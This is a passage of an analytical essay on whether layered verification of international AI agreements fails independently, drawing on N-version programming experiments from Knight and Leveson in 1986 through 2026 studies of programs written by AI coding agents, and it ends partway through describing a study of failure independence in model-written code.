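# Design diversity and the independence of AI verification layers: what the evidence from N-version programming and later work shows

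## What layered AI verification assumes about independence

Design diversity is the practice of building components that do the same job in different ways, so that they are less likely to share design faults. Its best-known form in software is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs separately from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority output. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence now use a related idea, layering several kinds of checks so that a state that evades one still faces the next. Commissioning the checks from different vendors, with different code and developers in different countries, strengthens these layers only to the extent that the checks then fail on different occasions. Engineers have been collecting evidence since the 1980s on whether design diversity has this effect.

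States would want such checks because a state that holds back a powerful model until testing is complete loses time to rivals that do not do the same. It may also gain little safety, since a rival's careless system could still help terrorists obtain a weapon that threatens everyone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that states have an incentive to defect because the developer keeps most of the benefit while the catastrophic risk spreads across humanity, so each state may race ahead even if all of them would have preferred to coordinate. An agreement can change this only if each party can tell whether the others are keeping it. It might require developers to test every leading model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before deploying it widely, or forbid anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation.

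### The six-layer proposal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published in July 2025 by the American research institute RAND and not yet peer reviewed, examines how to combine the checks. It covers only computing that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for months, and it splits the verifier's work into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that the inspected state did the computing it declared; that the declared models, data and code meet the rule; that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs; and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist. A state that cheats needs to beat the checks on only one task and will presumably choose the one where detection is least likely, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest task.

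They describe six verification layers, and define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms, one for each task. A complete layer could therefore show by itself whether a state is complying.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness, in the judgement of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Early versions exist but are probably hackable; a remedy may mean replacing the chips |
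| Network taps | Attached devices sample the data that chips exchange | Weaker taps could go onto existing hardware; the strongest need redesigned parts beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Attached meters record power draw and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of declared work | Could go onto existing hardware; detecting faked work remains unsolved, and error margins are wide |
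| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations confidentially | Could start soon; results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents exist; results depend on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, signals and cyber intelligence | Already in use for other treaties; third parties cannot easily check the findings |

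The authors expect the three hardware layers to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations and anchoring trust in hardware. Software often cannot fix a flaw in a chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A treaty signed now would therefore rely mostly on the three layers that depend on people talking or on spying.

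Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", meaning that a full version of each could do the whole job without the others, and that each has its own assumptions and trade-offs. This definition does not establish that the layers' failures are unrelated, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge several ways the failures could coincide.

The largest of these is decentralised training. If a violator could train a dangerous model on thousands of consumer devices, the chip features, the taps and the sensors would all miss it, because all three monitor specialised AI chips. The personnel layers might still work, since such a scattered project would need many accomplices. But automation threatens those layers. The published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, each of them a possible whistleblower or interviewee. As AI systems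 take over engineering work, that number could fall, which would weaken all three personnel layers. So the six layers look rather like two groups of three, each with a development that could disable most of the group. Both developments come with progress in AI and could well arrive in the same years.

Other dependencies are narrower. The on-chip layer addresses hidden data centres with chips that block forbidden work. This requires first finding the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and human sources, so Baker and colleagues count the mechanism as only partly redundant with the rest. Network taps placed further from the chip capture less of the traffic, and may supplement the re-running of declared work rather than provide the separate guarantee intended. All the technical mechanisms also need secure equipment, from the verifier's own software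 to the silicon, and they share many of the difficulties of getting it.

Some dependence between layers helps the verifier. To defeat the chip features, a state has to assign people to find a weakness, tamper with hardware or slip an altered design into a factory, and any of them might talk. The personnel layers therefore make the technical ones less likely to fail. But a state that can keep a small team silent defeats the personnel layers and also removes the protection they gave the chips.

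Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open, jointly vetted designs for the attached taps and sensors, to reassure both sides that the devices hide no spying functions. This is a sensible way to build trust, but any fault the vetting missed would be in every device. For equipment that the verifier operates, they suggest the opposite precaution of running computations on devices from several suppliers, to expose a backdoor (a deliberately hidden weakness) that the suppliers had not coordinated. The parties to an agreement would have to decide how much common vetting to give up for more variety.

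### The Oxford and MIRI reports

A second long report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, came out the same month from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It sets out the multiplication behind the argument for stacking. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The report makes this conditional on the two mechanisms' strengths and weaknesses being independent. With no assumption about how the failures overlap, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and at 5% the mechanism with the 20% failure rate adds nothing.

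The report's main technical proposal shows how hard the condition is to meet. It describes two ways for a state to prove what its data centres computed. The first uses confidential computing, in which a processor runs code inside a protected area (a trusted execution environment) and the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, about what it is and what software it runs. The second puts verification hardware into the network and produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of data without revealing it, for all the traffic. The report argues that, run in parallel, these would be two independent mechanisms "backed by different roots of trust". Yet both rely on cryptographic commitments, on inspection and monitoring of hardware, on first-rate security, and on a neutral data centre that the parties build together and where the final tests take place. Someone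 who corrupted that data centre would not need to break the chips or the network hardware to defeat both mechanisms. The report's appendix adds that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines every form of governance through hardware.

The Oxford report is much more pessimistic than the RAND paper about verification that relies on personnel. A government can hide a violation from the people enrolled in a whistleblower programme, choose staff for loyalty, or threaten their families in private. Harack and colleagues conclude that such programmes are useful in open settings such as academic research, but assume that they are not useful for militaries or secret state projects. They also expect little from interviews where the stakes are high, because states would never agree to searching ones. If they are right, two of the six layers can provide only supporting evidence in the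 cases that would worry a treaty partner most. National intelligence, which they treat separately, is still crucial for exposing false or incomplete declarations. They are more hopeful about timing, and judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Some off-chip devices might need only several months of focused work.

The third report, by Scher and Thiergart, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose governance team has also published an example treaty to prohibit superintelligence (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). They say that, against state adversaries, verification and enforcement should make violations orders of magnitude more expensive or time-consuming, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They allow that weaker measures could still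 be useful, "especially when stacked together". For locating AI chips, they compare physical inspection, which is feasible now, with chips that report their own position, which they estimate are at least two years away. Although the two methods are very different, both depend on a secure chip supply chain, because inspectors never see smuggled chips and a chip sabotaged in the factory can report a false position.

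Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective", but the Oxford report doubts it. MIRI's later *Summary* of their report claims only that whistleblowers can provide additional verification, and it still describes current chip security as inadequate against a well-resourced attacker. Agreement among the three reports counts for a bit less than agreement among three separate opinions would, because Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Scher is an author of both the Oxford and MIRI reports.

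No international agreement was known to use such layers at the end of September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the United States and China had just agreed to an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

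### Faults, failures and the meanings of independence

Reliability engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect in a design, and a failure is the wrong result that the defect produces on some input. For example, if the software in a power sensor misreads chips that run below their normal voltage, the fault is present from the day the device ships, but no failure occurs until somebody runs chips that way. A demand is an occasion on which a component must respond correctly, described by its full input. For a verification layer, the failure of most interest is a miss, in which a violation takes place and the layer does not report it.

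A common-mode failure happens when several components fail on the same occasion because of something they share, such as a processor used in two different instruments, a supplier, a mistaken assumption or a badly worded rule. Two components are statistically independent if one's failure leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. In symbols, P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails), which implies that P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails). Multiplying miss rates is valid only when this second equation holds.

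The word "independent" gets attached to at least three different situations, and much of the confidence in layered verification comes from sliding between them.

Separate organisations are independent in that neither takes orders from the other, but two inspectorates that answer to rival governments may still buy the same meter from the same factory. Conversely, a single company could make both a power meter and a network tap that work in almost entirely different ways. A treaty can require separate organisations, and inspectors can compare two designs, but only data on failures, or a strong argument about their causes, can show that the failures are statistically unrelated. Separate organisations and different designs do not guarantee this. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, programs that people had written separately failed together more often than they would have if their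 failures had been independent.

Much of the variety among the six layers is functional diversity, which means checking the same fact through different physical quantities or principles, such as power draw, network traffic and an engineer's testimony. Ordering two power sensors from vendors in different countries is design diversity within one layer. Results about one kind of diversity do not automatically carry over to the other, and most of the evidence from software concerns design diversity.

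### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If every layer covers the task a violation is aimed at, the violation escapes only when all the layers miss it. If three such layers each miss one violation in ten, and their failures are statistically independent, all three miss the same violation with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in 1,000.

Now suppose that something the layers share makes all three miss at once in 5% of cases, and that each layer still misses 10% overall. Each layer's miss rate in the remaining 95% of cases, x, must then satisfy 0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, so x is about 0.053. If the layers are independent outside the shared cause, the chance that all three miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.0501. Roughly 5% of violations escape, about 50 times as many as before.

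Adding layers does not fix this. Six independent layers that each miss 10% of violations would together miss one in a million. If all six share the same cause of failure, the miss rate stays at about 5%, because that cause accounts for almost all the remaining misses. Even a shared cause that makes all three original layers fail in only 1 in 1,000 cases roughly doubles their combined miss rate, from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

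Testing the layers separately would not show how often they fail together. In every version of the example, each of the three layers catches nine violations in ten, so separate tests would give the same results whether the stack let through one violation in 1,000 or one in 20. Testers can detect the difference only by presenting the same violations to all three layers and counting how many get past all of them.

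## Experiments with human programmers

N-version programming began as an attempt to apply a hardware technique to software. Engineers protected computers against worn-out components by running three copies of a circuit and taking the majority output, which helps because components tend to wear out at different times. Running three copies of one program does not protect against a design fault, because every copy contains the fault. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed having separate people write the versions.

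As the separately written versions run, a voter compares their results at agreed cross-check points. Avizienis conjectured that separate programming efforts would rarely leave faults that cause similar errors at the same point in two versions. If failures are statistically independent and each of three versions fails with a small probability p, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3p². If each version fails once in 1,000 runs, the system would then fail about three times in a million runs.

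Gains of that size made some engineers think they could test each version less. One suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg. Nobody had yet tested whether such programs fail independently. In two of the earlier experiments, researchers had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could not have noticed an error the versions shared.

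### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment designed around that missing test. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, all from advanced computing classes, each completed a Pascal version of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

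The problem came from an aerospace company. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by electronic mail, sending the answer to everyone if a question revealed a general flaw. Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs to use for debugging. A program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the collection. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program and made the accepted programs look more diverse than they were.

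Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. They estimated that a million unusual radar events like those in the test cases would occur over about 20 years of operation.

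The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times, a little under 1%. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed. But 1,255 of the tests made at least two programs fail.

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
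| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would occur even among independent programs, so the question is how many to expect. Let pᵢ be the observed failure rate of version i. Under independence, the chance that no version fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one version fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

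The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying this by a million tests gives the expected count. With the published failure rates, the expected count is about 126 or 127, depending on rounding, and the observed count was about ten times that. The standard deviation of the expected count is about 11. Knight and Leveson calculated z, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts, as 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have led them to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

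The excess of joint failures varied widely between pairs of programs. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times in the million tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about 2 tests (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000), but they did so on 325. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on all of those tests too. By contrast, version 22 was the least reliable program but failed together with version 6 only 15 times, against about 11 expected.

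Distance between the programmers did not prevent common faults. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had identified at the time of their analysis involved versions from both universities, whose students were 3,000 miles apart and mostly strangers. Using different programmers in different places is part of what a treaty would gain by commissioning equipment from different national developers, but in this experiment the failures were still strongly dependent.

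The same data also show how much a second version adds, which is closer to the question for layered verification. From the published counts, an average version failed on about 702 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. A second version therefore cut the failure rate about 54-fold, but if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.4 in a million. The acceptance tests were very unlikely to reveal this difference, because each program had to pass only 200 tests and an average pair failed together about once in 77,000.

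### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of these involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles, although the specification asks the program to compare the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic both comparisons give the same answer. With limited precision, two different angles near 0 or 180 degrees can appear equal, because the cosine hardly changes there. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. That is more than chance would produce, but it is a small number for a mistake that four people made in the same way.

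Another fault involved three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and checking whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed, but the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. By chance alone, the two versions would almost never have failed together.

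Knight and Leveson attributed one fault to the programmers' misunderstanding of numerical analysis and the other to their misunderstanding of geometry, not to the specification. They also suggested why so many of the surviving faults were shared. Compilers and ordinary testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss misconceptions that many people hold. If so, testing improves every version but makes the remaining faults less diverse.

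Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced each version's failures to its code in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. The researchers also found programs that failed together because of apparently different errors. Some special cases in the input caused difficulty at several steps of the solution, so two programmers could make mistakes at different steps and their programs would still fail on the same radar data. Eckhardt and Lee had already built a mathematical model in which some inputs are more likely than others to make programs fail together.

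This finding limits what an inspector can learn by reading two designs. Two programs with no fault in common can still fail on the same inputs, while the cosine mistake appeared in four programs but seldom made them fail together. Brilliant and colleagues also judged that minor changes to the conditions in which people develop the software would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

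*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps of the inputs for which such faults produce wrong output. Knight and Paul Ammann held most of a program's inputs fixed, varied two of them across a grid, and marked the points where the output was wrong. The wrong answers formed patches with no correct answers inside them, and the patches varied enormously in size. A grid with points 0.2 apart showed one patch, while another required points a millionth apart. Tests that use values close to a tiny patch but outside it will not reveal the fault.

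### Objections and replies

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered their criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected to the use of students. Most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that experience had not obviously helped. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a Virginia student with no professional experience. Knight and Leveson thought professionals' mistakes might be even more alike than students', but they had no data on this.

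Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu also considered the programs too small to allow much diversity. The specification was six pages long and the shortest program had about 300 lines, whereas UCLA's flight-control experiment had a 64-page specification and at least 1,250 lines per program. Knight and Leveson replied that both sets of programs were tiny compared with industrial software, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They added that their specification was short because they had removed every hint about how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, and the UCLA researchers had acknowledged that part of it was overspecified. Knight and Leveson's reply seems fair on diversity, but it does not show that large programs would behave like small ones. They had said in 1986 that their result applied only to duplicating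 small pieces of a larger system.

The main complaint came from Avizienis, who argued that Knight and Leveson had imposed no particular development process on the students. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the procedure in his own earlier papers, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also denied that UCLA had obtained a different result. In UCLA's flight-control experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages, and the researchers reported that identical faults were rare, with one matching pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But independence is a property of failures, and the researchers had counted faults without testing for independence. Testing after acceptance found five more faults,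 including another identical pair.

Other criticisms were mistaken about what Knight and Leveson had done. One was that they had compared only the final launch decision, when they had compared all 241 results. Another was that the 200 acceptance cases were the only testing, although the students had tested their own programs beforehand. Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because, he said, nobody could repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published the full specification, and in 2026 other researchers used it to repeat the study with programs written by AI models (The Shape of Code, *reliability via n version programming*, 2026).

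They conceded that they had studied only one task. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives good reason to think that task was unusually unfavourable. The launch program joins many conditions with "or", so a single true condition makes the combined answer true. A mistake in one condition therefore shows only on inputs where all the others are false, and those inputs are the same for every version.

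Suppose that two versions independently miscalculate a condition 10% of the time, but that the error affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on 1% of inputs. Each version then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. They fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, of inputs, which is 100 times the product of their visible failure rates. Bishop reports that this masking effect could raise the launch program's joint failures by one or two orders of magnitude, and calls the task something of a worst case in this respect. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. But masking occurs to some extent in any program that reduces many inputs to a few outputs, such as one that turns thousands of power readings into one alarm.

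Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption did not hold for the problem they had set, and that reliability calculations based on it may be too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming does not work or that nobody should use it. They suggested that a system with more versions might still reach a required reliability if engineers calculated that reliability with a model that allows for coincident errors. But they opposed relying on the method for extreme reliability. American aviation regulators wanted failures of critical aircraft systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee that.

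### Later experiments

The strongest confirmation came from a larger study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991). Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program that calculates acceleration from a set of sensors after identifying any broken ones. John Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author, and the development process resembled UCLA's. In 921,000 simulated uses, the versions again did not fail independently.

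This program had little scope for the masking effect, so the dependence needs another explanation. Bishop attributes most of it to near-identical faults, which arose when programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. As many as five versions contained the same fault. Two dissimilar faults also produced many coincident failures, because both were in the part of the program that diagnoses broken sensors. Whenever a sensor's status changed, each faulty version was liable to choose the wrong set of sensors, and the versions failed together in a burst.

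The two available accounts disagree about how much voting helped. Knight and Leveson's reply, written before the study appeared in a journal, gives an average failure rate of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop, writing after publication, says that a statistically unbiased estimate made the average trio only four times better than a single version. His later figure probably deserves more weight, but the gap is too wide to treat either as settled. Results also varied widely between trios. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of the possible trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

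The Project on Diverse Software bears more directly on national developers. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. When researchers ran the finished programs against each other, all the faults they found came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and none from design or coding. Five of these faults affected only one version, because the teams had read the text differently, but two affected two versions each. Working in three countries had given partial protection against a bad specification.

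A follow-up to that project switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs to measure how often each pair of faults caused failures together. The rates ranged from far above to far below what independence predicts. In some pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so at least one of the two was right on every input. Diverse programs can therefore fail together less often than independent ones would. However, nobody had planned these pairs, and researchers recognised them only after measuring the failures.

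Lyu and He's 1993 flight-control experiment gave some support to the critics' belief in a stricter process. It used a formal protocol for handling questions about the specification and tested the programs far more heavily than earlier experiments had. After the first round of acceptance tests, seven of the 12 versions were free of known faults, and an average trio was about 13 times more reliable than a single version. After the second round, 11 were free of known faults, so every possible trio masked all failures. The better process seems to have worked mainly by leaving fewer faults. When 11 of 12 programs are sound, the independence of failures hardly matters, because there are almost no failures left to coincide. The designers of a treaty's monitoring equipment could learn from this, but they would need a way of knowing that most of their devices are sound.

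### Several versions or one good one

*N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), by the British software engineer Les Hatton, gives a more favourable view of the evidence. Hatton accepted that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but argued that independence was the wrong standard for somebody deciding what to build, who should instead compare several versions with the single program that the same effort could produce. He thought that no known technique would improve one program by as much as voting among several versions would.

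Knight and Leveson's data show why the argument is attractive. Based on their table of coincident failures, a trio picked at random from their 27 programs would have produced a wrong majority answer, or no majority, on about 37 tests in a million. A single program picked at random failed on about 702 in a million, so the trio was about 19 times better. If failures had been independent, the trio would have failed on about one test in a million, making it more than 600 times better than a single program. Three programs cost roughly three times as much to write as one, so a 19-fold improvement is very good value unless extra testing of one program could do as well.

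There is little evidence on whether the effort of writing several versions would improve reliability more if spent another way. Knight and Leveson noted that only one of the university experiments, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, had compared N-version programming with alternative uses of the effort. Bishop similarly argues that a single version would also improve if its developers spent the money on more testing and analysis. On his figure for the NASA programs, using three versions gave only a fourfold improvement, and it is much easier to believe that one program could improve that much with triple the budget.

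Averages over all possible trios can also make the method look slightly better than it would be for a buyer, who gets one particular trio. Suppose a buyer had chosen versions 3, 8 and 20 from the Knight–Leveson collection. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 tests, so the vote could not have produced a correct majority on any of them. Version 8 running alone failed only 323 times, so adding the other two would have made the system slightly less reliable. All three programs had passed their acceptance tests, and they came from two universities on opposite sides of the country.

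Bishop considers N-version programming a viable option, alongside careful quality control, when engineers understand the requirements well and have no other way to do the job, as in railway signalling. If they can protect a plant with functionally different systems, he thinks diversity at that level may be a better use of resources, because several programs that correctly implement the wrong requirement will all be wrong at the same time.

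## Experiments with programs written by AI

The cost of writing several versions has limited N-version programming to a few fields, such as aircraft and railways. AI models that write code remove most of that cost, but they may also make the versions more alike. If two rival states each commission software to read power meters, and both teams use the same AI model to write it, the two programs could contain the same mistake even though the teams never spoke.

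This is quite likely to happen without anyone planning it. According to *PatchyBFT* (2026), a paper on using language models to diversify fault-tolerant systems, more than 84% of developers use AI to generate code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the term "shared generative substrate" for the training data, model family, safety training, vendor and surrounding software that such tools have in common. Under the main standard for independent checking of software, independence depends on whether the checker's methods, management and budget are separate from the developer's. Two organisations can meet all three criteria while licensing the same model.

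Buying from different vendors helps less than it seems to, because vendors train on much the same public code and sometimes build on the same base model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% had vulnerabilities and the models made broadly the same errors. Thomas (2026) warned in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that several language models might share weaknesses, just as people who were taught similarly do. Two research teams published measurements of these shared weaknesses in summer 2026.

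### Knight–Leveson with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 missile-defence experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting programs. They used 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and had each model write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. Every agent received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers, but no hint about algorithms.

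Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 never became usable files, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a program that failed. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 on a million random inputs, using the 1986 definition of a failure. Of these programs, 27 never failed, 20 failed fewer than 1,000 times each, and one failed 10,469 times. The acceptance tests were a weak filter, since a program as bad as the worst of the 48 would pass them about one time in eight.

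There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed together, compared with 115.36 expected under independence. The z value of 29.20 rules out independence here too. Joint failures were 3.7 times as frequent as expected, compared with ten times for the students' programs, which makes the AI programs look less alike than the students' programs.

That impression is misleading because the count of 429 includes each input only once, however many programs failed on it, and because the worst program alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within each language the excess is far larger, with observed coincidences ranging from 17.5 times the expected number in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

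In the published figures, the 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the programs all match each other, which makes 120 pairs, and two others match each other. The 16 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The other published correlations fit if two more programs, including the worst one, also failed on those inputs. On this reconstruction, 11,844 of the possible groups of three would never produce a wrong majority, which matches the number Ron and colleagues report.

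| | 27 student programs (1986) | 48 AI programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Average joint failures per pair | 13 | about 57 |
| Most programs failing on one test | 8 | 18 |

The AI programs were individually better than the student programs, but their failures were much more alike. Adding a second student program cut the failure rate about 54-fold, while adding a second AI program cut it only about sevenfold.

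Using a different language or a different agent system did not reliably prevent two programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 761 pairs of programs in different languages, only 146 have a defined correlation between their failures, because each of the other pairs includes a program that never failed. In 81 of those 146 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agent systems, 158 have a defined correlation, and in 87 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

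### One mistake in three languages

Most of these shared failures come from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle, the circle through all three, if the triangle they form has no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise the two can be very different. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they do not.

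Another shared fault involves the angle at one of three points. The specification does not settle whether a program should measure the interior angle, which is at most 180 degrees, or may use the outer angle, which can be up to 360. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because the interior angle is below 180 degrees by more than a given margin whenever the outer angle is above 180 by more than that margin, and vice versa. But the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a tiny fraction of their size, so the two methods can disagree when an angle is very close to the limit. The reference program uses the interior angle. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outer angle, and Ron and colleagues counted the disagreements as failures. If the reference program had used the outer angle, programs that used the interior angle could have been counted as failing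 instead.

Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the angle rule, but the circle mistake seems to be an ordinary geometry error, much like the misunderstandings that Knight and Leveson found among their students, and clearer wording would not necessarily have prevented it. The size of the overlap also depends heavily on this one fault. If the agents had got the circle right, up to 43 of the 48 programs would have been faultless on these tests, and the study would have had very few failures to correlate. Another specification might contain no requirement that invites such a shared mistake, or it might contain several.

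Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) describes a rerun of two programs that had each failed 421 times in data from Ron. Both programs came from the same kind of experiment, but they were written by different vendors' models in different languages. On each of five new sets of a million inputs, their failure counts differed by at most two. The faults are probably variants of one mistake, with small differences in the surrounding code.

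That rerun also shows how much the results depend on chance. Ron and colleagues write that no admitted Codex program failed, but the blog's table, which appears to cover a slightly different collection of programs, includes two Codex programs that did, one of them about 10,000 times. Since the researchers ran each combination only once, one vendor's clean record is weak evidence of reliability.

### How much voting helped

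Ron and colleagues are positive about N-version programming despite the shared failures. They formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and took the majority result on every input. Average failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio, and 11,844 trios (68%) never failed.

Much of this comes from having good programs in the collection, where a program picked at random had a 56% chance of being flawless. A trio cannot produce a wrong majority if two of its members never fail, and with 27 flawless programs, 10,296 trios have at least two. In the other 7,000 trios, at least two members are imperfect, so the vote succeeds only if they fail on different inputs. Only 1,548 of those trios (22%) got through the million tests without a wrong majority.

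One program also accounts for much of the fall in the average. Its 10,469 failures contribute 218 to the single-program average of 387, and voting almost eliminates them because the other two members of a trio outvote it on most inputs. Without that program, by the reconstruction above, voting would reduce the average from about 173 to 123, or by 29% rather than 66%. If failures had been independent, the average trio from the full collection would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs.

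Voting did protect against choosing a very bad program. The worst trio failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. A buyer who cannot tell good programs from bad ones might reasonably pay for that protection. But any trio with at least two programs that share the circle mistake failed 419 times, and nearly a third of all trios (5,406) fit that description.

### A test on 224 problems

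The circle mistake is a reason to use more than one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming contest problems. The models worked in five languages and received three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style.

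They started from 1,651 problems and removed those that were too hard, too easy or too short to be informative. As a buyer would, they discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests, which was 41% of them. They ran the remaining programs on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

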